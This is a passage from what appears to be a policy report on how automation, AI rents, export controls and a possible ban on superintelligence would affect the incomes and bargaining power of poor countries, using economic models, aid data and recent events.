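Korinek and Stiglitz argue that automation can make a whole country poorer, not just the workers it replaces, even while the world as a whole gets richer. Poor countries export labour, either directly through services or indirectly through the goods their workers make. If technology reduces the world's need for labour, the price of those exports falls, while the price of imported food and machines may not.

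In their simplest model, capital and labour together produce everything. (Capital here includes machines and the skills of educated workers.) Let k be the amount of capital per worker in the world, and α the share of income that goes to capital. The price of labour is then:

(1 − α) × kᵅ

Automation raises α, which reduces labour's share of output but increases output, so the price of labour can rise or fall. Suppose α rises from a third to a half. If the world has twice as much capital per worker as the new method needs before it starts to raise output, output rises by 12 per cent and the price of labour falls by 16 per cent. If it has ten times as much, output rises by 47 per cent and the price of labour rises by 10 per cent. Workers lose in the first case because machines replace them without raising output much.

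A country that exports clothing to buy food is in particular danger, because if its export prices fall far enough, its factory workers' wages may no longer feed them. Korinek and Stiglitz think the same could happen to some exporters of raw materials, because AI may help manufacturers use less of them. But AI also needs copper, cobalt and other minerals, so Zambia and DR Congo might export more.

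The usual remedy for people who lose from trade or technology is to compensate them by taxing the winners. That is much harder when the winners live in California and the losers in Bangladesh, because no government can tax one group to pay the other. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that poor countries will no longer be able to grow by exporting labour-intensive goods alone.

Optimists' simplest reply is that such exports have continued to grow. Bangladesh sold more clothing in 2025 than when the paper came out, and Vietnam's exports rose from about $280 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2024. Economists have also been too gloomy before. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves recall that Gunnar Myrdal predicted in the late 1960s that Asia would never develop. The growth in exports is good evidence that the route is still open, but AI that could replace most factory workers doesn't exist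 yet.

The optimists can also point out that capital doesn't stay fixed. When automation makes machines more profitable, people build more of them, and k rises. In the model with only capital and labour, this eventually makes workers better off. The result can fail if production also needs something that is hard to make more of, such as land, minerals or skilled workers. The owners of that scarce input may then take all the gains, and unskilled workers may still lose in the long run. Even where workers eventually gain, this may take longer than a clothing worker's career.

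Poor countries' own exporters can use AI too. By Rodrik's rule, anything that makes their factories more productive helps them keep jobs, so an AI tool that schedules machines or finds faults in cloth could be good for employment. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati 2026) explains that the effect on foreign currency depends on who uses the AI. An exporter who uses a foreign AI system instead of local clerks can sell more abroad and so earn the foreign currency to pay for it, while an accountant with only local customers sends money abroad for the AI without earning any foreign currency.

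In his model, when trade balances, a country's income is:

(Tradable output − exporters' payments for foreign AI) ÷ (share of spending on tradables + share on local services × part of their revenue paid to foreign AI)

Tradables are goods and services that people can sell across borders. Suppose a country spends 30 per cent of its income on tradables and 40 per cent on local services that could use AI. If it produces 30 units of tradables and pays nothing for foreign AI, its income is 100. If local service firms start sending a tenth of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, its income falls to about 88 unless tradable output rises by 13 per cent. This assumes wages are already as low as people will accept, so they can't fall and lead exporters to hire more workers. Consumers may still be better off, because the services get cheaper.

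The effect of automation depends heavily on how much of the saving the foreign AI supplier keeps. Using Brazil as an example, Levy Yeyati calculates that more AI in local services would reduce real output if suppliers kept more than about 15 per cent of the saving, however cheap the AI was to run. For exporters the threshold is 66 per cent. He has no data on what share suppliers keep, and his accounts for Brazil predate generative AI. But the large gap between the thresholds gives poor countries a reason to encourage AI in export firms first.

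Finally, a country may find other work for its people. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest farming, health care and tourism, where they think AI is further from replacing people. Tourism brings in foreign currency, and farmers with better advice may have more to sell. But nurses whose patients are poor can't earn much more until their patients do, so health care alone can't raise incomes the way clothing exports did in Bangladesh.

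On balance, the optimists are right that ordinary AI and robots will probably make it harder, but not impossible, for poor countries to grow through exports. Their arguments are much weaker if superintelligence comes with cheap, skilful robots. If machines can do nearly all work for less than a poor person needs to live on, they will also do most of the work created by extra demand from rich countries.

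### What a ban preserves

A ban on superintelligence would do little for a call-centre worker in Manila, because AI that the ban would still allow is already taking over the routine part of her job. Even during the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, companies could keep using models already on sale. If a ban also slowed the fall in AI prices, it would save some service jobs but keep prices higher for the AI tutors and medical advice that poor people use.

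A ban would protect more of the jobs that today's AI can't do, such as sewing, assembly, handling complicated customer problems and designing large software systems. That protection could be temporary, because engineers might build a good sewing robot without superintelligence, and none of the proposals described earlier prohibits ordinary robots. Under most of the proposals, a ban would probably only delay such machines.

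We can also estimate what a delay is worth to the 20-year-old. Suppose it gives her a one-in-twenty chance of getting a factory job that superintelligent machines would otherwise have taken, and the job would raise her income by half for ten years. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, where a year of life at the poverty line is worth about 2.4 years' consumption, the extra income makes each of those years worth about 17 per cent more to her. Her expected gain is 0.05 × 0.17 × 10, or less than a tenth of a year of ordinary life.

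The gain is far larger if the ban gives her whole country time to industrialise. Suppose exports raised her income by 3 per cent a year for 20 years, and it then stayed at that level for her remaining 30 years. That would be worth about ten extra years of ordinary life to her. In this report's first calculation, a race to superintelligence was better for her than a permanent ban by 1.8 years. The two would be equal if the ban raised her country's chance of industrialising by 18 percentage points.

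A gain of 18 points may be possible for a girl in Bangladesh or Ethiopia, where factories and ports already exist, but it seems far too high for one in Niger or South Sudan, which export hardly any factory goods. War, bad roads and a lack of electricity have kept factories out of those two countries for decades, and a ban wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

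## Find out who would receive the income from advanced AI

When AI does work that people used to do for wages, some of the money goes to the owners of the models, chips and data centres. AI rents are the part of this income that exceeds the cost of providing the models, chips and data centres. If nearly all of the owners live in rich countries, a poor country can fall further behind them even while its workers earn more than before.

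### Why wages could converge while incomes diverge

Economists have used the Heckscher-Ohlin model for about a century to study how trade affects wages. Its simplest form has two regions, North and South, and two kinds of labour, skilled and unskilled, meaning workers with and without much formal education. Each region exports goods that rely on the kind of labour it has plenty of, so Taiwan sells microchips and Bangladesh sells T-shirts. In the model, trade gives workers of the same kind the same wage everywhere, so the North is richer only because more of its workers are skilled and skilled workers earn more.

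Now suppose AI can do skilled work but not unskilled work. Expertise becomes plentiful, so its price falls. Unskilled work becomes more valuable because each sewing machinist or builder can use more cheap design, planning and accounting. In the extreme case, skilled workers earn no more than unskilled workers, and the wage gap between the regions disappears.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. The North has 20 people, half of them skilled, and the South has 80, a tenth of them skilled. Before AI, a skilled worker earns 3 and an unskilled worker earns 1. After AI, everyone earns a wage of 1.5, and the owners of AI receive rents equal to the world's total wages.

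| | Before AI | After AI, wages only | North owns 80% of AI | South owns 61% of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, North | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Average income, South | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| North's income as a multiple of the South's | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

If the North owns 80 per cent of the AI, the gap more than doubles even though wages become equal. The South still ends up better off than it began. To keep the gap from growing, the South has to own 61 per cent of the AI in this example, and about two-thirds in a fuller version of the model. The share is so high because most people live in the South, so the rents there are divided among more people. Poorer countries other than China own perhaps a few per cent of the world's AI capital.

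The model assumes both an endless supply of AI and lasting high profits, which is possible only if a few companies can keep prices up. The result would reverse if those companies competed hard, because the price of AI work would fall towards the cost of running it and most of the gain would go to users. With almost no excess profits going to AI's owners, the South could catch up without owning any AI.

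The assumption that AI replaces skilled workers is also doubtful. If AI makes them more productive instead, their wages rise, and the North pulls ahead on wages as well as rents.

In the model, skills also account for the whole income gap, but they probably explain only about half of it. If Northerners earned three times as much as Southerners with the same education, both before and after AI, the North would start out five times as rich, which is closer to reality. If rents again equalled wages, the South would then need only about 32 per cent of the rents to keep the gap from growing, because the gap would already be so large. The two-thirds figure is therefore sensitive to the model's assumptions, though even 32 per cent is far more than poorer countries own.

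Finally, the model doesn't include growth, so it leaves out the export jobs that poor countries may lose. It also treats the South as a single owner. If Chinese companies earned a large share of AI rents, the South as a whole would look better off, but a farmer in Malawi would receive none of the money. Hosting a foreign company's data centre doesn't count as owning AI, because the host country gets payments for land and electricity, which don't grow as AI becomes more valuable.

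### When machines replace less educated workers

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) reaches a gloomier result. Its "robots" include software as well as machines, and replace workers in general or unskilled workers in particular. The paper examines the effect of robots becoming twice as productive in both a rich and a poor region.

The rich region gains more because it already uses more robots, which save more money where wages are higher. In data from 43 countries in 2010, a country with 10 per cent higher manufacturing wages had about 17 per cent more robots per worker. In the simplest version of the model, if robots replace workers easily, output per person eventually rises by 39 per cent in the rich region and by much less in the poor region.

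Investment makes things worse for a time because savers in the poor region buy shares in the profitable new robots abroad, so less money goes into factories at home and output falls. Later, the savers' income from the robots lets the region consume more than it produces. If the government stops money from leaving, the region avoids most of the slump but gives up nearly all of the later gain. People on $3.00 a day have hardly any savings to invest, so they would go through the slump but receive little of the later income.

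If robots replace unskilled workers, the poor region can also become permanently poorer because its export prices fall, as Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Alonso and colleagues add that this price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. Trade therefore works in largely the same way in both models, but they differ in which workers the machines replace.

Today's AI is closer to the first model, since it mostly does office work. Superintelligence with cheap, skilful robots would be closer to the second, or would replace both kinds of worker. A ban that stopped AI between those stages might let unskilled workers keep the wage gains from the first and avoid the losses from the second, but nobody knows whether the stages would be that distinct.

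The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also expects divergence, but for reasons that have little to do with trade. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, before which incomes differed little between the world's regions. It describes gaps in countries' ability to use AI and in how badly AI could hurt them. In Asia and the Pacific, about a quarter of people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. China holds nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents. Women's jobs are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation.

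These measures show how prepared countries are, but not that incomes have begun to diverge. In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, an unskilled worker gains from AI even if she never uses a computer, because her work becomes scarcer relative to expertise. UNDP doesn't rule out a better outcome. It wants neighbouring countries to pool computing power, data and models, which would give them some ownership as well as access.

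### Poorer, or only further behind

Relative poverty means having much less than other people, while absolute poverty means having too little to live on, whatever others have. The World Bank's poverty line measures absolute poverty, so the number of global poor does not rise just because someone in California becomes a trillionaire.

Banning superintelligence to limit inequality may therefore leave poor people with less. In the example above, AI raises the average Southern income from 1.2 to 1.9 while the gap grows from 1.7 times to 4 times. Preventing this would keep the world more equal but the South poorer. Most of the global poor have little formal education, and unskilled workers do even better than the Southern average, since their wage rises from 1 to 1.5 before they receive any rents. Setting aside the risk of catastrophe, someone who gives priority to the worst-off has no reason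 to prefer the ban in such a case, as we saw when discussing Parfit.

Greater inequality can make poor people poorer in absolute terms, because rich people may compete with them, for themselves or their machines, for things that are hard to produce more of, such as land, energy and food. American demand for maize to make ethanol helped to push up food prices in 2007 and 2008, and the World Bank's president warned that the increase could drive 100 million people deeper into poverty. If a family spends half its income on food and its income rises by 30 per cent, a 60 per cent rise in food prices cancels the gain. Whether superintelligence would have this effect depends on whether it increased the supply of food and energy faster than its owners increased their demand.

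Inequality can also reduce poor people's political influence, and with it their ability to protect what they have. But people often mistakenly cite a widening gap as proof that the poor are becoming worse off. Someone who opposes superintelligence for the sake of the poor needs evidence about poor people's incomes, and the Alonso model supports that case better than the Heckscher-Ohlin model does.

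### What the promises to share are worth

People who expect enormous AI rents often propose sharing them. The best-known scheme for companies is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. A company that signed it would promise, before it was rich, to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their illustration, the company gives nothing until its annual profits reach 0.1 per cent of world output. It then gives 1 per cent of profits above that level, 20 per cent of profits above 1 per cent of world output, and 50 per cent of profits above 10 per cent. A company with profits of 2 per cent of world output, about $2.2 trillion, would owe roughly $230 billion a year, slightly more than all rich countries' official aid in 2024.

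Signing early makes sense because the promise costs little while the profits are unlikely, but a company can rewrite the promise before it has to pay. OpenAI, for example, once limited its investors' returns and promised anything above the limit to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit instead received a stake of about 26 per cent, which may turn out to be worth a great deal.

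Bostrom and colleagues propose compensating everyone exposed to the risk, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They think this could become very cheap. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A sufficiently rich state could end poverty worldwide with 0.1 per cent of its income, so it would hardly matter whether it gave 0.1 or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something.

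Foreign aid is the closest test we have of this. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid (Sumner 2020). According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the main donors gave about 0.54 per cent in 1961 and 0.33 per cent in 2024, although their incomes per person had roughly tripled. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the target in 2024, and the United States gave 0.22 per cent. Aid has since fallen by about 20 per cent, according to the Center for Global Development.

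Bostrom and his co-authors could reply that a smaller share of a larger income still comes to more money, and donors do give far more than in 1961, even after inflation. But ending extreme poverty may already be cheap, and the low cost evidently hasn't been enough to make rich countries pay for it. Suppose people below the $3.00 line fall short of it by 90 cents a day on average, and that a dollar buys two and a half times as much where they live as in the United States. Closing that gap for 808 million people would cost about $106 billion a year, or one-sixth of 1 per cent of the donors' income, if every payment reached the right person. Official aid in 2024 was twice that, but poverty continued, partly because donors also spent the money on other things, including about 13 per cent of it on refugees in their own countries.

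The most detailed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors offer it as a recommendation and not a prediction. The American government charges companies for permits to run computing power and robots, and pays most of the proceeds to its citizens. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. About 4 billion adults elsewhere, excluding China, get $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, gives different figures for Americans, namely $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.)

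By Benzinga's figures, an American would get about 38 times as much as a Malawian at first and 100 times as much in 2035. The $1,200 payment is still more than most people at the poverty line now consume in a year, and it would buy far more in Malawi than in the United States. The payments would end most extreme poverty but make the world much less equal. They would cost $4.8 trillion a year at the start, about 75 times what the United States gave in aid in 2024.

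Even the plan's supporters don't count on sharing with other countries. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario" and says it isn't strictly necessary. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that the people who wrote the plan give it or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

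Most proposals that politicians and companies are now discussing would share AI income only within one country. OpenAI's proposal would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies through a public fund, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. In *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, a founder of this new American group wants a safety net for people in all countries but is "very pessimistic" about getting one, because the United States is the country that can tax the main AI companies and American politics is so hostile to foreign aid.

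A few proposals are global. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a worldwide dividend from AI wealth. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, suggests in *The Manila Times* that the world should limit the share of its wealth any small group can hold. Both proposals would need the agreement of the governments whose citizens own the AI.

In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing AI where people use it instead of where companies host it. A poor country might do this without depending on foreign generosity, but the tax raises little where people buy little AI. If the average person in a country spends $10 a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax raises $1 per person a year.

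Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* gives a reason for more optimism. Nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labour the market doesn't value, especially the old, and nothing forces it to stop. But those people are citizens of the countries that support them, and many of them vote. Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations, warns that redistribution depends on powerful people staying willing to share. States without leverage have few ways to make them keep sharing.

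*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* suggests that rich countries may also share the income out of self-interest, for instance to win other governments' cooperation on AI rules. Self-interest may be more reliable than generosity, but the money would tend to go to countries with something to offer in return.

### What a share of AI profits would pay

To judge any promise of this kind, we can work out what it would pay each poor person:

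Payment per person = AI profits × share given ÷ number of recipients

The table assumes that the whole sum reaches the 808 million people below the poverty line. The profits are hypothetical, and the first share is the rate at which rich countries gave aid in 2024.

| AI profits a year | 0.33% given | 1% given | 10% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $4 | $12 | $124 |
| $10 trillion | $41 | $124 | $1,238 |
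| $100 trillion | $408 | $1,238 | $12,376 |

On the assumptions used above, the average poor person needs about $130 a year to reach the poverty line. Giving 1 per cent of $10 trillion would nearly cover this, but giving at the rate of foreign aid would not. Finding the poor is also hard, as the attempts in Bangladesh showed. Paying everyone in the world avoids that problem but makes each payment about a tenth as large.

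The value of a promised payment also depends on the chance of receiving it. If the 20-year-old from the earlier calculations received AI 2040's first payment of $1,200 every year from the arrival of superintelligence, she would be nearly four times as rich at local prices. On the logarithmic curve, each year of her life would be worth about 55 per cent more to her. If superintelligence brought her nothing else, a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would be better for her than a permanent ban only if she had at least a 45 per cent chance of getting the money. If her chance were one in ten, the most risk she should accept would be about 5 per cent.

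## Assess the bargaining power of poorer states with and without a ban

Rich countries are more likely to keep a promise to share AI income if breaking it would hurt them. Poorer states have this leverage today because richer ones want their workers, minerals, customers, military bases, votes and help in controlling migration. They can also play one great power off against another. If one or two countries controlled superintelligence, they might need much less from everyone else.

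### What gives poorer states leverage

A government can sometimes win concessions by withholding workers. In 2018 the Philippines stopped new workers from going to Kuwait after police there found a Filipina maid's body in her employers' freezer. Within months Kuwait agreed to let Filipino domestic workers keep their passports and phones.

Minerals can give a country more bargaining power. DR Congo mines about 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, which manufacturers use in batteries. Its government suspended exports in February 2025 and later set quotas, and the price more than doubled by the end of the year. A large market also helps. In 2016 India's telecoms regulator blocked a Facebook scheme that gave people free access to a few websites, including Facebook, but the company kept investing in India. Most poor countries can't expect a company to keep investing after a decision like that, since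 low-income countries together produce less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

Other countries benefit from their location. Djibouti, a country of about a million people at the mouth of the Red Sea, hosts American, Chinese, French, Japanese and Italian bases, and the American lease alone brings in about $63 million a year. In 2024 the European Union promised Mauritania €210 million, largely for help in stopping boats bound for the Canary Islands. Votes are valuable too. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rises by an average of 59 per cent while it holds a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

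Rivalry between great powers makes all of these worth more. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union financed much of it instead. After the Soviet Union collapsed, rich countries cut their aid from 0.33 per cent of their income in 1992 to 0.22 per cent in 1997, although their own budget deficits also contributed.

The table gives the likely effect of superintelligence on each source of leverage, assuming that the countries that build it can control it.

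| Source of leverage | One country controls superintelligence | Two rivals control it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Much weaker | Much weaker | Machines do the work for less |
| Minerals | Stronger at first | Stronger | Chips, robots and power lines need metals, until AI finds substitutes |
| Markets | Weaker | Slightly weaker | Poor customers matter less as machine owners get richer, though rivals still compete for users |
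| Military bases | Weaker | Stronger in a few places | Long-range weapons need fewer bases, but each rival wants to keep the other out |
| Votes | Weaker | Similar | A dominant country needs less approval from others |
| Control of migration | Uncertain | Uncertain | Machines can guard borders, but lost jobs may drive more people to leave |
| Great-power rivalry | Gone | Remains unless the two collude | A country can't threaten to go elsewhere if there is nowhere else |

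*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a worst case for the Global South in which only its land and natural resources still matter to the countries with advanced AI. Colonial powers exploited people but depended on their labour, whereas machines could mine copper with hardly any local help. A country's minerals can therefore become more valuable while its government becomes weaker, especially if a foreign power could take the mines by force. The gains would also be uneven, because countries with few minerals, such as Bangladesh, would mostly lose.

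### A calculation for one deal

Economists often assume that two equally patient bargainers split whatever they gain by reaching a deal. Let T be what a deal is worth to a poor state and a great power together. Let A be what the poor state could get elsewhere, and B what the great power would have without the deal. Then:

Poor state's gain = A + ½ × (T − A − B)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

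| Situation | T | A | B | Poor state's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals want the deal | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Only one power is left | 100 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| That power can also manage without the deal | 100 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| The same, but the poor state has a free AI model of its own | 100 | 25 | 60 | 32.5 |
| One power is left, but it badly needs the minerals | 300 | 10 | 150 | 80 |

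In the last row the poor state gets only 27 per cent of the value of the deal, compared with 60 per cent in the first, but it ends up with more. A falling share therefore does not prove that a country is losing. Without a second bidder, though, the poor state does better than in the first row only if the deal adds more than 110 to what the great power would have without it. A country with a rare mineral might meet that condition, but one that mainly offers cheap labour probably would not.

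### How few suppliers there are

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, rich and poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that companies rent out much of this computing power over the internet, so its users may be in other countries.

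Ownership is just as lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. Including smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total, would raise the Chinese share to only 7 or 8 per cent.

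China is a weak second supplier of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. The United States and China also both rely on suppliers elsewhere. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China is a stronger competitor in AI models, which its companies often publish for anyone to download.

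### When a supplier's government cuts off access

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how suddenly users abroad can lose access. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred the company from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls the order the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to advanced AI. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

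The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for foreigners of every nationality, including people from poor countries such as Malawi. Lawyers at Mayer Brown call this unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq). On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos restriction, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). American organisations were the first to get access to Mythos, while Anthropic still had to agree wider access for foreign partners with the government (MLex 2026).

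The government acted because it was worried about a reported way around Fable's safeguards, not to hold poor countries back, and Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained available, so most foreign users could switch to those for the 18 days. They could not have done so if Fable had been the only system of its kind and their hospitals had depended on it. Poor countries had no say in imposing or lifting the order.

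Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The American government can add more countries, and chips already installed abroad may need new permission if a data centre starts renting enough computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

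The American government has reason to worry about servers being diverted to China. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. But a Brazilian start-up has to apply for a licence even if it has never dealt with China.

### Exclusion before full automation

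A country's people can also lose bargaining power while their work is still useful. Lechuga López and Lara think AI systems will increasingly decide who gets loans, insurance, supply contracts and public benefits. These systems favour people whose identity, sales and product quality they can check from digital records. A market trader who deals in cash has few of these records, so a system may refuse her a loan even though her business is sound. Without the loan she sells less, leaves even fewer records, and looks like a worse risk the next time she applies.

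Lechuga López and Lara offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure how often it happens, but something similar has happened without advanced AI. Between 2011 and 2018 the number of foreign banks willing to handle payments for other countries' banks fell by about a fifth, partly because checking small customers in risky countries cost more than the business earned. In 2023 some European buyers cut their orders of Ethiopian coffee ahead of a European Union law that would require them to give the coordinates of the land where it was grown. The coffee's quality hadn't changed, but few small farmers could supply the coordinates.

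Digital records can also help people get credit. Kenyan lenders began using mobile-money histories to make small loans to people without bank accounts. Tavneet Suri and colleagues (2021) compared Kenyans just above and just below the credit score needed for one of these loans. Families just above the cutoff were about 6 percentage points less likely to cut back on expenses such as food, medicine or schooling after a bad harvest, illness or other shock. AI that could judge a farmer's crop from a photograph might help lenders extend credit further.

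Whether AI includes or excludes a poor borrower or supplier depends largely on what lenders and buyers gain by dealing with her. A ban on superintelligence would change little of this, because today's software can already score loans and screen suppliers.

### Rulers who don't need their people

A state's bargaining power helps poor people only if their government uses it for them. A rough sum keeps the two apart:

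Gain to the poor = state's gain × share that reaches them

If one state gets 60 from a deal and passes a third of it to its poor, while another gets 80 and passes on a tenth, the poor receive 20 in the first state and 8 in the second. Judging the deals by what each government gets would wrongly rank the second as better for the poor.

Rulers have more reason to share when they depend on their people for taxes, work and military service. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied this in Kananga, a city in DR Congo, where the provincial government sent property-tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents there became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. People who had to pay evidently expected more in return, or saw for the first time that the state could get something done.

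Oil shows what can happen when rulers have another source of money. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found oil in the 1990s, but its child vaccination rates remained among the lowest in the world. The same president has ruled since 1979. Income from foreign-owned robots or automated mines could have a similar effect and would come with even fewer jobs.

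Economists and political scientists disagree about whether resource wealth usually makes governments worse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Botswana spent its diamond revenue on schools and clinics, and in 2024 its ruling party handed over power after losing an election. But it already had fairly accountable institutions when the diamond money arrived, and most poor countries today do not.

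Even rulers with oil wealth need soldiers who will obey them, which gives their citizens some protection that automation could remove. In August 2024 Bangladesh's generals decided that their troops would not fire on protesters to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day. With armed drones, she would not have needed the troops' cooperation. Lechuga López and Lara expect wealthy people in poor countries to stay connected to the AI economy while the poorest drop out of it, so those in charge might not feel the loss themselves.

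Some of this could also happen under a ban. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after protests, and that the software then made protests less likely. Most ban proposals would leave such systems legal.

### Open models, competition and better advice

Optimists think poor countries could gain bargaining power from AI, for example by using open-weight models. Developers publish the trained numbers that make these models work, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. A foreign government can't switch off a copy on a computer in Nairobi. Singapore's SEA-LION models, designed for Southeast Asian languages, build on open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so if one of these companies stops publishing, SEA-LION's makers can switch to another's models.

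Good analysis has already helped a poor government renegotiate a deal. In 2023 state auditors in DR Congo found that Chinese companies were gaining far more than the country from a 2008 agreement to exchange copper and cobalt for infrastructure. The next year the companies agreed to raise their spending on infrastructure from $3 billion to as much as $7 billion. An AI adviser could do similar analysis for a ministry with three lawyers, read every clause of a trade treaty overnight, and tell a small delegation what the other side was likely to accept.

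The benefit would be smaller if the mining company had a much better adviser. A ministry that relied on a foreign company's AI might also reveal its bargaining position to that company, though it could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. A country that has nothing the other side wants would have no leverage even with a perfect adviser.

Cheap access to AI also doesn't necessarily spread power. Mark Zuckerberg has promised personal superintelligence for everyone. In a response for the Lowy Institute, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue that if his company, Meta, supplied AI to people and governments across Southeast Asia, it could make them more capable while increasing its own power over them. They recall that Facebook's subsidised access in poor countries in the 2010s mainly helped Facebook grow, and that in Myanmar the platform spread hate speech faster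 than its moderators could handle.

The optimists' case is stronger for current AI than for superintelligence, because several companies now compete to supply AI and good open models exist. A government that feared Mythos would be unlikely to let anyone publish a far more powerful system, and even if someone did, a poor country would need chips to run it.

A ban could protect this advantage by stopping the best closed models from pulling far ahead of the open ones. It could also destroy the advantage if lawmakers decide that open models are too risky because nobody can recall them or stop people from modifying them. The Sanders and Casar summary also covers models that someone could easily modify to exceed its limit, which might deter American companies from publishing their best models.

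### What a ban would keep in place

If a ban worked, no country could use superintelligence to gain a decisive lead over the rest. Some supporters consider this a reason to sign, even apart from the risk of extinction. They expect the first country with superintelligence to stop others from building their own, as the early nuclear powers tried to do. A monopoly on superintelligence could restrict other countries more than a nuclear monopoly does, because it could limit what they can invent as well as how they can fight.

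This argument depends on superintelligence obeying the country that built it. If nobody could control it, the ranking of states would hardly matter, and the case for a ban would rest on the risk of catastrophe. The argument also depends on the ban binding the leading countries. If one secretly broke it while everyone else complied, the others would have given up their best chance of keeping pace.

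A ban that caps the leading countries can help poorer ones catch up, provided it leaves them room to grow. Suppose the leading country's AI capability is 100 and a poorer country's is 10 but growing by 20 per cent a year. If a ban holds the leader at 100, the poorer country draws level in about 13 years. It never does if both grow by 20 per cent a year, or if the ban limits chips so tightly that the poorer country stays at 10. Critics worry that a ban would make the present ranking permanent, because the United States would keep most of the world's computing power and its companies would keep their models, data and customers, while latecomers would face new restrictions. Under the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, a university in Nairobi could need international monitoring for a cluster of eight good chips.

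### The bargain of the nuclear treaty

The critics' main precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. It divides its members by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it.

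The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Some of the restraint came from American security guarantees rather than the treaty.

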